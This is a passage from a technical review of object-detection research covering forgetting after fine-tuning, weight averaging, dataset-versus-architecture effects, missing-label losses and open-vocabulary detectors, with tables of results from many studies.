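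The distinction limits what the study can show about novel objects. The 21,861 objects in the main test belong to classes the detectors had already learned, so the loss of these objects measures forgetting rather than how well a detector generalises to true unknowns. The 691 LVIS classes the detectors hadn't learned are closer to novel objects, and coverage of those improved slightly. But even they are mostly known unknowns, since many of these objects appeared without boxes in the COCO pretraining pictures.

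The three detectors tended to lose coverage of the same classes. Across 333 LVIS classes with at least ten labelled objects each, the changes in coverage for any two detectors had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.63 at an IoU of 0.5. The correlations were weaker but still positive after the researchers adjusted for each detector's starting coverage. They were also positive when one detector was trained on tabletop images and the other on car parts.

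The shared pattern can't come from one detector's design. It could reflect how the objects look, or which examples COCO contains, since all three detectors had learned from COCO. After accounting for a class's starting coverage, the researchers found that only the elongation of its objects helped predict its loss, and this explained less than 8% of the remaining variation.

### New images or a new class list

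Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes both the pictures and the list of classes. If an object appears in the new pictures but its class is no longer on the list, it counts as background, which could explain why the detector gets worse at finding such objects.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the objectness training of YOLOX and Faster R-CNN to leave out any region that matched no new label but that the pretrained detector had scored at 0.5 or more as an object. The excluded anchors were fewer than 0.4% of the total but had supplied 37 to 67% of the training signal that pushed objectness scores down. The change recovered only 4.6 to 15.7% of the lost coverage at an IoU of 0.5. In Faster R-CNN, also protecting these regions in the second stage raised the recovery to about 20% on car parts and 23% on the tabletop dataset.

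Background suppression therefore explains less than half of this loss, but it may matter more when a detector first learns from COCO, which contains many kinds of unlabelled object. A set of 185 car pictures probably contains few unlabelled sheep or kites for the detector to learn to reject.

Much of the lost coverage seems to come from the change in images, not just from the omission of classes. COCO's validation images contain 2,225 objects whose classes are on the tabletop list, and the fine-tuned detectors lost coverage of these too. At an IoU of 0.7, Faster R-CNN lost 12.4 points on them, compared with 17.7 on the omitted objects. OWLv2 lost 42.2 points, compared with 52.2. A detector can apparently get worse at finding cups in COCO photographs even after further training on cups on a table.

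Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, found a similar effect while keeping the class list fixed. They trained a detector on one type of image after another and measured its recall regardless of class. After they trained the whole network or just its backbone on a new type of image, recall on the other types fell sharply. When they changed far fewer parameters, the detector kept more of its earlier recall but adapted poorly to the new images.

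Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, changing the classes but taking every picture from Pascal VOC. They taught Faster R-CNN five classes at a time over four stages. The proposal network's recall hardly changed, and most of the forgetting was in the classifier. When they gave the first-stage detector the proposals from the last stage, its AP on the original classes fell only from 77.4 to 76.1. However, they had added machine-made labels for the earlier classes, which should have kept those objects from being treated as background. They also allowed 1,000 proposals and used an IoU threshold of 0.5, and much of the loss in the before-and-after study would have disappeared under those conditions too.

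Together, these experiments suggest that new images can damage a detector's ability to locate objects, while new classes mainly damage its ability to name them. An obvious next test would be to fine-tune on a more varied dataset of the same size. The before-and-after study tried this with 247 VOC pictures, but the fine-tuning lowered AP on that dataset's validation images from 74.20 to 55.30. The study excluded this run from its results because the fine-tuning had failed at its own task.

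The earlier report by Minderer and colleagues also shows that the choice of test images can hide a loss. They fine-tuned OWLv2 on LVIS without the labels for its rare classes, then tested it on those classes and on 13 datasets of other kinds, including specialised ones. For a medium-sized version, AP on the rare classes rose from 34.9 to 44.6, but average AP on the 13 datasets fell from 53.0 to 50.1. Minderer and colleagues suggest that the rare classes benefited from similar common ones. For example, training on "bird" may help the detector find herons. In a separate test with a smaller version, the loss on the 13 datasets grew with longer fine-tuning. The largest version had no such loss, and its AP was 49.9 before fine-tuning and 50.1 after. All these scores depend on naming objects as well as locating them, so it's impossible to tell from them whether coverage fell.

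### Why tests on the new dataset don't reveal the loss

A validation set of car parts has no labelled sheep or kites. A detector's AP on that set depends only on how it handles the labelled parts, so two detectors could have the same AP and very different coverage of other objects. The researchers found two YOLOX models that both had an AP of 18.16 on car parts, but one covered 61.13% of the omitted objects at an IoU of 0.7 and the other covered 72.50%. They estimated the 72.50% figure from a series of mixed models, not from a separate training run.

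The researchers compared pairs of YOLOX models that differed in random seed or in how much of the network had been fine-tuned. The model with the higher AP on the new dataset had the higher coverage in only 12 to 21% of pairs, so picking the model with the higher AP was a worse way to find the one with higher coverage than picking at random. Fine-tuning more layers improved AP but reduced coverage. For RF-DETR, the two measures were almost unrelated.

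Measuring coverage instead takes one extra evaluation before fine-tuning and one after, on a labelled dataset such as COCO that contains the omitted classes.

### Mixing the old weights back in

Freezing part of the network and training only the rest is a common precaution, but it was unreliable in the before-and-after study. With OWLv2 and YOLOX, training fewer layers preserved more coverage. But Faster R-CNN lost 36.98 points at an IoU of 0.7 when the researchers froze its backbone and trained its later layers on car parts, compared with 30.08 when they trained the whole network. RF-DETR also did worse with some of its layers frozen than with none.

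A simple average of the two versions worked better. If θ<sub>pre</sub> stands for the numbers stored in the pretrained network and θ<sub>ft</sub> for those in the fine-tuned one, the mixed network is

θ = α θ<sub>pre</sub> + (1 − α) θ<sub>ft</sub>.

The researchers recommend α = 0.25, so a weight of 0.8 before fine-tuning and 0.4 afterwards becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The new classification layer has no counterpart in the pretrained network, so it stays as it is. Mixing the weights needs no further training.

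It raised coverage in all six combinations of detector and dataset the researchers tested. AP on the new dataset fell by less than one point in four of them and by at most 2.47 points in the other two. Larger values of α reduced AP much more. YOLOX's AP on the tabletop dataset was 79.98 with α at 0.25, 66.61 at 0.5 and 24.18 at 0.75.

The mixture has to include both the trained weights and the running averages of internal signals that many networks store to keep those signals on a consistent scale. In YOLOX, mixing these averages accounted for about a third of the recovered coverage on car parts and over half on the tabletop dataset. Recalculating them from the new images, a standard way to adapt a network, gave about the same AP as mixing them but lower coverage.

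Minderer and colleagues found that averaging OWLv2's weights from before and after fine-tuning gave a better compromise between LVIS and the 13 other datasets. Another method adds a penalty during training for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. The penalty beat averaging in 22 of 24 comparisons on Faster R-CNN but did worse in all 24 on YOLOX, so neither method is best for every detector.

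Adding small modules while leaving the original weights unchanged can also limit forgetting. *DitHub* (Cappellino, Mancusi and colleagues, 2025) adapted Grounding DINO to 13 datasets in turn. With a separate module for each class, the detector's COCO AP fell from 47.41 to 47.01. With TFA, an older fine-tuning method, it fell to 30.97. *Task-Agnostic Incremental Vision-Language Object Detection via Prompt Augmentation and Distribution-Aware Fusion* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with its own version of TFA and found a much smaller fall, from 48.4 to 42.7, so the amount of forgetting evidently depends on details of the training. The paper's own modular method kept COCO AP at 47.2.

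Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, report no forgetting even without such modules. They fine-tuned a small detector, YOLOv8n, on six kinds of fruit, then restored its original COCO output layers for testing. Its COCO AP was 0.367 whether they trained only the last layer or many of the layers before it. They checked that the saved weights had changed, but an identical score is hard to explain if the COCO predictions passed through the altered layers. The result is therefore weak evidence against the losses found in other studies.

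Open-vocabulary detectors can learn new objects without changes to the network. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2025), in *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting*, taught a detector called GLIP new "words" by adjusting only the numbers that represent them in its text input. The detector therefore works exactly as before when a user searches with ordinary words. With three examples per class, AP on a dataset of aerial pictures rose from 7.1 to 21.2. Fine-tuning the whole network reached 32.6, but with far more examples, since it used all the training pictures.

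## Separating the effect of the dataset from that of the architecture

Whether a detector misses an object depends on its training images and labels, but also on its architecture, its loss, how long it trained, and the test images and labels. Most comparisons change several of these at once. If a RetinaNet trained on street scenes misses a wheelbarrow that a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO finds, the cause could be the training images, the labels, RetinaNet's architecture or its focal loss.

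The choice of dataset seems to matter more after long training than after short training. When Michaelis and colleagues trained their one-shot Faster R-CNN for three times as long, AP on held-out classes fell from 22.8 to 21.9 on COCO but rose from 28.0 to 28.7 on LVIS.

### Designs that isolate the dataset

Researchers use several designs to hold other causes fixed, but each leaves at least one alternative explanation:

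| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same images, different labels | Differences in scenes and image quality | New labels add positive examples and remove false negatives at the same time |
| Same number of images or boxes | An advantage from having more data | The selected images may differ in variety or difficulty |
| Several detectors crossed with several datasets | A result that holds for only one detector | Each detector may have its own pretraining and training settings |
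| Repeated random seeds | Luck in a single training run | Any bias that all the runs share |
| Synthetic scenes | Objects appearing only in their usual surroundings | Generated images may look artificial |

In *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025) kept COCO's images and used software to revise the labels. The number of boxes around people rose from 262,465 to 435,252, and the number around bananas from 9,458 to 49,705. They trained five detectors on the old and new labels and tested them on four datasets. The detectors consistently did better when trained on the new labels, so the benefit wasn't specific to one architecture. But some new boxes replaced a single box around a group of objects, so the revision changed both the labelling convention and the number of missing labels.

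Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, held the number of boxes constant instead. They trained Faster R-CNN either on all the images with some of the boxes deleted, or on fewer images with every box kept. The smaller, fully labelled set gave a higher AP on both VOC and COCO. It probably contained less variety, which should have been a disadvantage, so the harm from unlabelled objects must have outweighed this.

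Training a detector repeatedly with different seeds shows how large a difference has to be before it means much. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi et al., November 2026), a study of litter and recycling, trained the detector YOLO26-s three times on each dataset. Its AP varied between runs by up to 2.7 points in nine of ten tests and by 6.8 points in the other. Many comparisons of architectures rest on smaller differences between single runs.

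The test labels can also affect which detector ranks higher. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) found significant changes in ranking after it improved the outlines of COCO's objects and added outlines for objects that had none. It scored detectors on outlines instead of boxes, so rankings based on boxes may change less.

### A two-by-two comparison

Michaelis and colleagues trained one-shot versions of two detectors on two datasets, which allows a simple calculation. The table gives the gap in AP between trained and held-out classes:

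| | COCO | LVIS | Difference between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.9 | 3.5 | 23.4 |
| RetinaNet | 31.7 | 3.7 | 28.0 |
| Difference between detectors | 4.8 | 0.2 | |

Changing the dataset changes the gap by an average of (23.4 + 28.0) / 2 = 25.7 points, compared with (4.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.5 points for changing the detector. On this measure, the dataset's effect is about ten times as large.

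The two effects also depend on each other. RetinaNet's gap is 4.8 points larger than Faster R-CNN's on COCO but only 0.2 points larger on LVIS. The difference between these two figures, 4.6 points, is called the interaction. It is larger than the detector's average effect of 2.5 points, so saying that RetinaNet simply adds 2.5 points to the gap would be misleading.

The calculation overstates the dataset's effect, partly because a small gap isn't always a good result. A detector that found nothing at all would have a gap of zero. With Faster R-CNN, AP on trained classes was 49.7 on COCO but only 31.5 on LVIS, which leaves less room for a gap. AP on the held-out classes alone gives a different picture:

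| | COCO | LVIS | Difference between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 22.8 | 28.0 | 5.2 |
| RetinaNet | 18.9 | 24.7 | 5.8 |
| Difference between detectors | 3.9 | 3.3 | |

The average difference is now 5.5 points between datasets and 3.6 between detectors. The dataset still matters more, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of ten.

Another problem with both tables is that Michaelis and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it was trained on. The difference between the COCO and LVIS results therefore includes the effect of using two tests with different classes and labels.

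Their experiment with LVIS labels on COCO images avoids this because they tested both versions on COCO. The LVIS labels reduced Faster R-CNN's gap from 26.9 to 11.2 points, but mostly by lowering AP on trained classes.

They didn't repeat this test with RetinaNet, but they did with a larger backbone, ResNeXt-101. These are the AP figures for held-out classes, all on the same COCO test:

| Faster R-CNN's backbone | COCO labels | LVIS labels | Difference between labels |
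|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 23.5 | 27.4 | 3.9 |
| Difference between backbones | 0.7 | 2.4 | |

This is the fairest of the three comparisons, and it gives the smallest effect of the data. The broader labels add about 3 points on average and the larger backbone about 1.5. The larger backbone also helped more when trained with the broader labels, perhaps because with only 60 training classes it used its extra capacity to memorise them. Michaelis and colleagues repeated each test with different example images but report no repeated training runs, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance.

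### Varying the training data and the detector in turn

Lenhard, Kels and Koch measured both effects on one test set in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (November 2026). They trained the same detector, YOLOv8l, on five sets of thermal video and tested each version on CST, a varied collection of drone footage. They trained every model from scratch, so earlier training on other images couldn't affect the results.

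| Training set | Training frames | AP on CST, IoU 0.25 | AP on CST, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 124,301 | 74.7 | 72.6 |
| LRDDv3 | 18,460 | 42.6 | 28.8 |
| Hamburg2, both cameras | 49,741 | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Hamburg2, FLIR camera | 26,368 | 27.7 | 23.4 |
| Hamburg2, InfraTec camera | 23,373 | 13.1 | 11.9 |

Lenhard and colleagues also trained seven versions of YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on CST. At an IoU of 0.25, the models' AP ranged from 64.8 to 75.9, a spread of 11.1 points, compared with 61.6 points between training sets. They conclude that the training data matters more than the model.

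Part of the 61.6-point spread arises because one detector was trained on CST, while the others had no training images from CST's cameras or scenes. Without the CST-trained detector, the spread is 29.5 points, still well above 11.1. But the seven models all belong to one family, while the datasets differ in camera, viewpoint and labelling, so a more varied set of models might have produced a wider spread. The study also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds.

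The amount of training data doesn't explain the order, since LRDDv3 is the smallest set and did best after CST. How tightly annotators drew the boxes matters. LRDDv3's boxes are looser, and its lead over Hamburg2 shrinks from 13.5 points to 1.0 when the IoU threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

The two Hamburg2 cameras filmed the same drone flights, which helps isolate the effect of the camera. On FLIR video, the detector trained on InfraTec video did almost as well as the one trained on FLIR video (61.4 against 62.5). On InfraTec video, the detector trained on FLIR video did much worse than the one trained on InfraTec video (45.9 against 69.0). The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

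In a study from June 2026, Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, changed one property of the training set at a time. From one large pool, they drew sets of 3,000 images that were skewed in the number of objects per image, the size of the objects or the mix of classes. They also drew three sets with no deliberate skew. They trained YOLOv8m from scratch on each set and repeated the experiment with other pools:

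| Pool | Training sets | Lowest AP | Highest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, real images | 18 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| COCO, synthetic images | 18 | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| Open Images | 18 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| NuImages (street scenes) | 17 | 14.7 | 26.1 |

The unskewed sets did best. Within each pool, the architecture, training procedure and number of images stayed the same, so the choice of images alone could roughly double AP. But the number of boxes varied, because a set skewed towards images with few objects also has fewer labels. The size of the effect also depends on how strongly the researchers skewed the sets.

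Another of their experiments shows how a controlled comparison can still mislead. They kept the same 30,000 synthetic images but removed the labels of the rarest classes until only 10 of the 80 classes remained. AP, this time averaged over IoU thresholds, fell from 32.5 to 3.1. The test apparently still counted all 80 classes. If so, most of the fall came from including the 70 classes that no longer had training labels. If those classes scored zero and the other ten kept an average AP of 32.5, the overall AP would be 32.5 × 10/80 = 4.1.

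Nam and colleagues also made 18 sets of synthetic images with the same layouts but a different appearance, and trained four detectors on each. For three of the detectors, including the transformer RT-DETR, they report rank correlations of 0.965 to 0.970 between AP and a measure of how closely the images resemble real photographs. If the training sets are ranked by AP, the rankings for any two of these detectors must therefore have a correlation of at least about 0.87. The comparison includes one version of each detector trained on real COCO images, which makes agreement easier. Still, a training set that was good for one architecture was generally good for the others.

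### Testing every dataset against every other

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, kept the detector fixed. In this January 2026 study, they trained the same kind of Faster R-CNN on four datasets and tested each version on all four, counting only the classes that the training and test datasets shared:

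| Test dataset | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 28.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Objects365 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.6 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 27.5 |
| BDD100K | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 29.8 |

The table follows the paper's column headings for which dataset was used for training and which for testing. Parts of the paper's text swap the two, but the headings agree with the abstract, which says that detectors trained on narrow datasets do worst on broad ones. For example, the detectors trained on the two driving datasets almost completely failed on COCO.

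Differences in class names could explain some of these low scores. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore rescored the detectors after changing each predicted name to the most similar name in the test dataset. In their main results, this raised AP by only 1.2 to 3.6 points, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the images. But for the detector trained on Objects365 and tested on Cityscapes, another table in the paper shows AP rising from 26.8 to 47.5, while the main results show it rising to only 29.6. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the effect of names remains uncertain. Renaming also can't help with objects that the detector didn't draw a box around.

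With only one detector, the study can't show whether another architecture would lose as much. *WasteBench* crossed three detectors with six datasets. Its simplest task has a single class, waste, which removes the problem of names:

| Detector | AP on its own dataset | AP on the other datasets | Share kept | AP after training on the other five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-s | 69.2 | 17.3 | 25% | 36.8 |
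| Faster R-CNN | 73.5 | about 28 | 38% | 43.9 |
| RF-DETR-small | 77.1 | 37.0 | 48% | 45.3 |

All three detectors lost more than half of their AP on unfamiliar datasets, so the training data matters. The choice of detector also matters, and more so on unfamiliar data. The best and worst detectors differed by 7.9 AP points on the datasets they were trained on and by 19.7 on the others. RF-DETR-small trained on one other dataset did about as well as YOLO26-s trained on five.

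Bekhouche and colleagues point out that they compared whole training procedures, not just architectures. RF-DETR's backbone, DINOv2, had already learned from a very large collection of images, so some of RF-DETR's apparent architectural advantage may come from this extra training data. Separating the two effects would require giving all three detectors the same pretraining. Two of the waste datasets also leave some waste unlabelled, so their tests count some correct detections as false alarms.

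### Why there is no single way to divide the effect

When two causes interact, the share of the effect assigned to each depends on which one is changed first. In Michaelis and colleagues' results, replacing both RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN and COCO with LVIS reduces the gap from 31.7 to 3.5 points, a reduction of 28.2 points. The change of detector accounts for 4.8 of those points (17%) if it comes first, but only 0.2 (less than 1%) if it comes after the change of dataset. Neither order is more correct, though averaging the two results gives a convenient summary.

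The effects of missing labels and of the loss necessarily depend on each other. A missing label trains the detector to ignore an object only if the loss penalises it for detecting that object, and reducing this penalty helps little if the labels are complete.

Yang and colleagues tested such a loss in Faster R-CNN's proposal network. It treats unlabelled regions as a mixture of background and hidden objects. Let π be the share of regions that contain an object, *B*<sub>u</sub> the average loss from calling the unlabelled regions background, and *B*<sub>p</sub> the average loss from calling the labelled objects background. Yang and colleagues replace the usual background term with

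max(0, *B*<sub>u</sub> − π*B*<sub>p</sub>).

Suppose 10 of 100 unlabelled regions contain hidden objects that score 0.9, and the other 90 show walls that score 0.01. Each object has a loss of 2.30 and each wall a loss of 0.01, so *B*<sub>u</sub> is 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.239. If the labelled objects also score 0.9, π*B*<sub>p</sub> is 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.230. Subtracting this from *B*<sub>u</sub> leaves 0.009, the walls' contribution. The correction works this well only if the hidden objects score about the same as the labelled ones and the estimate of π is accurate. Yang and colleagues estimate π from the share of proposals that score at least 0.5.

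With the images, labels and architecture unchanged, the new loss raised AP from 33.6 to 36.6 on a part of Open Images, where many objects are unlabelled. On COCO with all its original labels, it raised AP by only 0.3 points. The gain was ten times as large on the less completely labelled dataset, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Focal loss is harder to judge. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020) found that RetinaNet, which uses focal loss, got much worse as labels were removed from VOC. It argues that one-stage detectors suffer most because every anchor contributes to training. *ComplETR* (2022) found that focal loss can help. Replacing it with cross-entropy in Deformable DETR lowered accuracy significantly with only 1% of the labels, and by less with 5%.

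A calculation suggests how both results could be right. If annotators boxed a random fraction *q* of the dogs, the best score for a dog under cross-entropy is *q*. With focal loss at its usual setting, and leaving out a constant that weights objects against background, the expected loss is

−*q*(1 − *p*)² ln *p* − (1 − *q*)*p*² ln(1 − *p*).

Finding the score *p* that minimises each loss gives these results:

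| Share of dogs labelled | Best score, cross-entropy | Best score, focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Focal loss raises the score of a dog when few dogs are labelled and lowers it when most are. The proportional increase is larger at 1% than at 5%, which matches the pattern in *ComplETR*. The best score isn't the same as AP, and real detectors can't reach it exactly, so this is only a possible explanation. It does show that the same loss can reduce or increase the harm from missing labels, depending on how many are missing. For a class with no labels at all, such as wheelbarrows in COCO, the best score is zero under both losses.

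## Detectors trained on very large vocabularies

Nobody can draw boxes around every kind of object, but the web has billions of pictures with text describing them. Open-vocabulary detectors learn from this text as well as from ordinary class lists, and the user types in the names of the objects to look for. A user can search for wheelbarrows, for example, even if no detection dataset has a wheelbarrow class. These detectors cover many more classes, but they can still miss an object that was too rare in their training data or that the user didn't name.

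### Matching regions to names

An open-vocabulary detector has one network for text and another for images. The text network converts each name into a vector (a list of numbers), and the image network produces a vector for each candidate region. Training moves a region's vector towards the vector of the words that describe it and away from those of other words. In use, the detector compares every region with every name supplied and gives each region the name it matches best, or no name if the best match scores below a set threshold.

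Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the vector for "bowl" is (1, 0), the vector for "vase" is (0, 1), and the vector for a region that shows a vase is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.6 with "bowl" and 0.8 with "vase", so the detector labels the region "vase". If the user asks only for bowls, the best match is "bowl" at 0.6, and the detector may label the vase a bowl.

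OWLv2 encodes the text and the image separately and compares them only at the end. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this an alignment-based design in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. Grounding DINO and LLMDet are fusion-based, so the names in the text also influence how the detector processes the image. This difference matters when names are missing.

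For a picture from a detection dataset, the training text is a string of class names such as "chair. fork. cup. cow." For other pictures, it is a caption with boxes linked to some of its phrases. If a captioned picture has no boxes, an existing detector can add them. *LLMDet* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 307,000 pictures, using a language parser to pick out noun phrases and another open-vocabulary detector to locate them.

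Learning from text changes how training treats an unlabelled object. If a picture contains a wheelbarrow and its text is "chair. fork. cup. cow.", training correctly lowers the wheelbarrow's match with those four words and leaves its match with "wheelbarrow" unchanged. If the text includes "wheelbarrow" but nobody boxed the object, training wrongly lowers that match too. Training may still discourage the detector from proposing regions that match nothing in the text.

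### Training data and rare classes

Researchers usually test large-vocabulary detectors on LVIS, because many of its classes have few pictures. These tests are mostly zero-shot, meaning the detector wasn't trained on LVIS's own labels. The objects may still be familiar to the detector, because a class that is rare in LVIS may be common in its training data.

Fu and colleagues collected these results on a subset of LVIS. GoldG is a collection of pictures with boxes linked to phrases, and V3Det is a detection dataset with 13,000 classes:

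| Detector | Main training data | AP, all classes | AP, rare classes | AP, frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Objects365, GoldG, 4 million captions | 27.4 | 18.1 | 32.7 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO | Objects365, GoldG, GRIT, V3Det | 41.4 | 34.2 | 46.2 |
| LLMDet | As above, then 1.1 million pictures with detailed captions | 44.7 | 37.3 | 50.7 |
| OWL-ST (OWLv2 before fine-tuning) | Web images with machine-made boxes | 34.4 | 38.3 | not reported |

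The first three detectors use the same type of backbone. LLMDet's AP on rare classes is double Grounding DINO's, but the gap between frequent and rare classes shrank only from 14.6 to 13.4 points, because AP on frequent classes rose by almost as many points. OWL-ST did better on rare classes than on LVIS as a whole, perhaps because the web text it was trained on covers a wider range of words, though its architecture also differs.

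A larger network didn't make up for narrower training data. A version of MM-Grounding-DINO with a bigger backbone, trained without V3Det, scored 28.1 on rare classes, while a medium-sized version trained with V3Det scored 37.5. Fu and colleagues suspect that the missing dataset explains the gap, but the two training sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate V3Det's effect.

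The experiments on LLMDet are better controlled. Further training on boxes and phrases alone raised overall AP from 41.4 to 43.8 but slightly lowered AP on rare classes, from 34.2 to 33.4. AP on rare classes rose when the detector was also trained to help a language model write captions of whole pictures and single regions. Leaving out the 307,000 captioned web pictures lowered AP on rare classes from 38.6 to 33.7. The paper gives both 37.3 and 38.6 for what appears to be the same full method, so differences of a point or two mean little.

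### Checked labels and hard negatives

SAM 3, a model from Meta, finds and outlines every object that matches a short phrase. To train it, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (*SAM 3*, 2025) collected checked labels for 4 million different phrases on 5.2 million images. One model proposes phrases for a picture, and another outlines the matching objects. Human or AI reviewers then reject bad outlines and check whether any matching objects were missed. A person corrects incomplete labels. As a result, training should rarely teach SAM 3 that a wheelbarrow doesn't match "wheelbarrow" just because its label was missing.

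The training set also contains hard negatives, which are phrases that match nothing in the picture although an earlier version of SAM 3 had outlined something for them. Carion and colleagues varied their number in a smaller training run:

| Hard negatives per image | Deciding whether the object is present (−1 to 1) | Outlining objects that are present (0 to 100) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
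| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The combined score is roughly the product of the other two. Nearly all of the gain came from better decisions about whether the object was present, while the outlines of present objects were about as accurate as before. This agrees with the experiments on background patches, where negative examples were useful when the object really was absent from them.

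No experiment removes only the completeness check. In the closest experiment, researchers kept food and drink out of SAM 3's training and then added machine-made labels for them. These labels helped much more after AI reviewers had checked both the outlines and whether any objects had been missed.

Another comparison suggests that the range of concepts matters as well as the amount of data. Carion and colleagues added to the training data a sample of either the human-checked set or a synthetic set labelled by AI models alone. On general web pictures, 1% of either set gave about the same score (30.8 for the human-checked set and 31.0 for the synthetic one). On specialised food and drink phrases, which only the human-checked set deliberately covered, the human-checked sample gave 33.4 and the synthetic sample gave 26.2. Even 45% of the synthetic set reached only 30.1 on food and drink.

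### Specialised images

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, assembled 100 datasets of things that web pictures rarely show, including X-rays, aerial views and factory defects. They removed datasets with common classes and checked the labels by hand. The table gives AP:

| Detector | All datasets | Flora and fauna | Industrial | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, zero-shot | 10.1 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
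| Grounding DINO, zero-shot | 15.7 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on ten examples per class | 33.3 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 17.9 |

On ODinW-13, an older collection with more familiar classes, Grounding DINO scored 49.2 zero-shot.

The low scores don't show that the detectors failed to notice the objects. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately included classes whose names are little help, such as the acronyms "DIP" and "MCP" or the volleyball terms "block" and "set". A detector that boxed every player but couldn't tell a block from a set would score badly.

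The search-and-rescue study separates the two problems somewhat better. Kim and colleagues photographed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags lying in forests. Grounding DINO's average recall on these belongings was 78.8% zero-shot, but its AP was 6.5. After fine-tuning, AP rose to 51.9, while recall rose only to 82.5%. The detector had already placed boxes on most of the objects before fine-tuning, but it ranked those boxes badly. However, the recall figure counts up to 100 boxes per image with no minimum score, so it includes boxes that a user would never see.

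Detectors also have difficulty with finer distinctions between types of waste. In zero-shot tests, Bekhouche and colleagues found that OWLv2's AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 42.4 when all waste was a single class, but 19.3 at the next level of detail. Grounding DINO's AP fell from 29.9 to 13.0.

Fine-tuning on a few examples is therefore an effective way to improve detection of the classes those examples cover, but it can worsen detection of everything else. OWLv2, for instance, began missing objects that were left out of its fine-tuning data.

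### The list of names as a second limit

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argued that open-vocabulary models still assume a closed world, because they are limited to the class names supplied in use, as earlier models were limited to their training classes. They tested seven detectors on 4,952 COCO images, giving each detector only the names of classes that were absent from the image, so that every box it drew was an error.

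The detectors made between 112,923 and 1,485,600 errors, or about 23 to 300 per image. The highest count is exactly 300 for every image, which suggests that it mainly reflects a limit on the number of boxes. The researchers also set no minimum score, so even low-scoring boxes counted. A fairer measure is how well a score threshold separates these errors from correct detections made with the full list. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, the errors made up only 6 to 22% of the remaining boxes.

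Adding random words to absorb unknown objects gave mixed results. With 100 such words, one detector's errors fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118 and its AP dropped by 2.9 points, but other detectors improved little. Miller and colleagues also tried longer lists of real class names, which made performance worse, but only on image classifiers. The detectors in this study are several years old.

In *The Cost of Omission* (November 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested newer detectors by searching COCO's 5,000 validation images for eight of the 80 classes at a time, chosen regardless of what each image showed. They counted a takeover whenever a box labeled with one of the eight names covered an object from the other 72 classes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, then chose up to eight extra names that suited each picture. The detector received these names as input but could not use them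 as labels.

| | Grounding DINO (large) | LLMDet (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 100 unnamed objects, eight names | 52.09 | 58.30 |
| Takeovers per 100 unnamed objects, extra names added | 10.44 | 24.35 |
| AP on the eight classes, eight names | 55.8 | 63.6 |
| AP on the eight classes, extra names added | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| AP on the eight classes, all 80 names | 72.0 | 76.5 |

AP here uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The score threshold was only 0.05, so many of the takeovers may have had low confidence. In one example, Grounding DINO labelled a vase "bowl" with a score of 0.294, so a threshold of 0.3 would have removed that detection.

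The extra names have to fit the picture. With names of objects that annotators had found there, Grounding DINO's AP rose by 12.4 points, but the same number of absent names added only 0.7. Zhang and colleagues explain this by how fusion works. Each region takes in a weighted average of information from the names. If *m* is the share of attention that goes to the added names, the new average is

*A*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *m*)*A*<sub>old</sub> + *m* *A*<sub>added</sub>.

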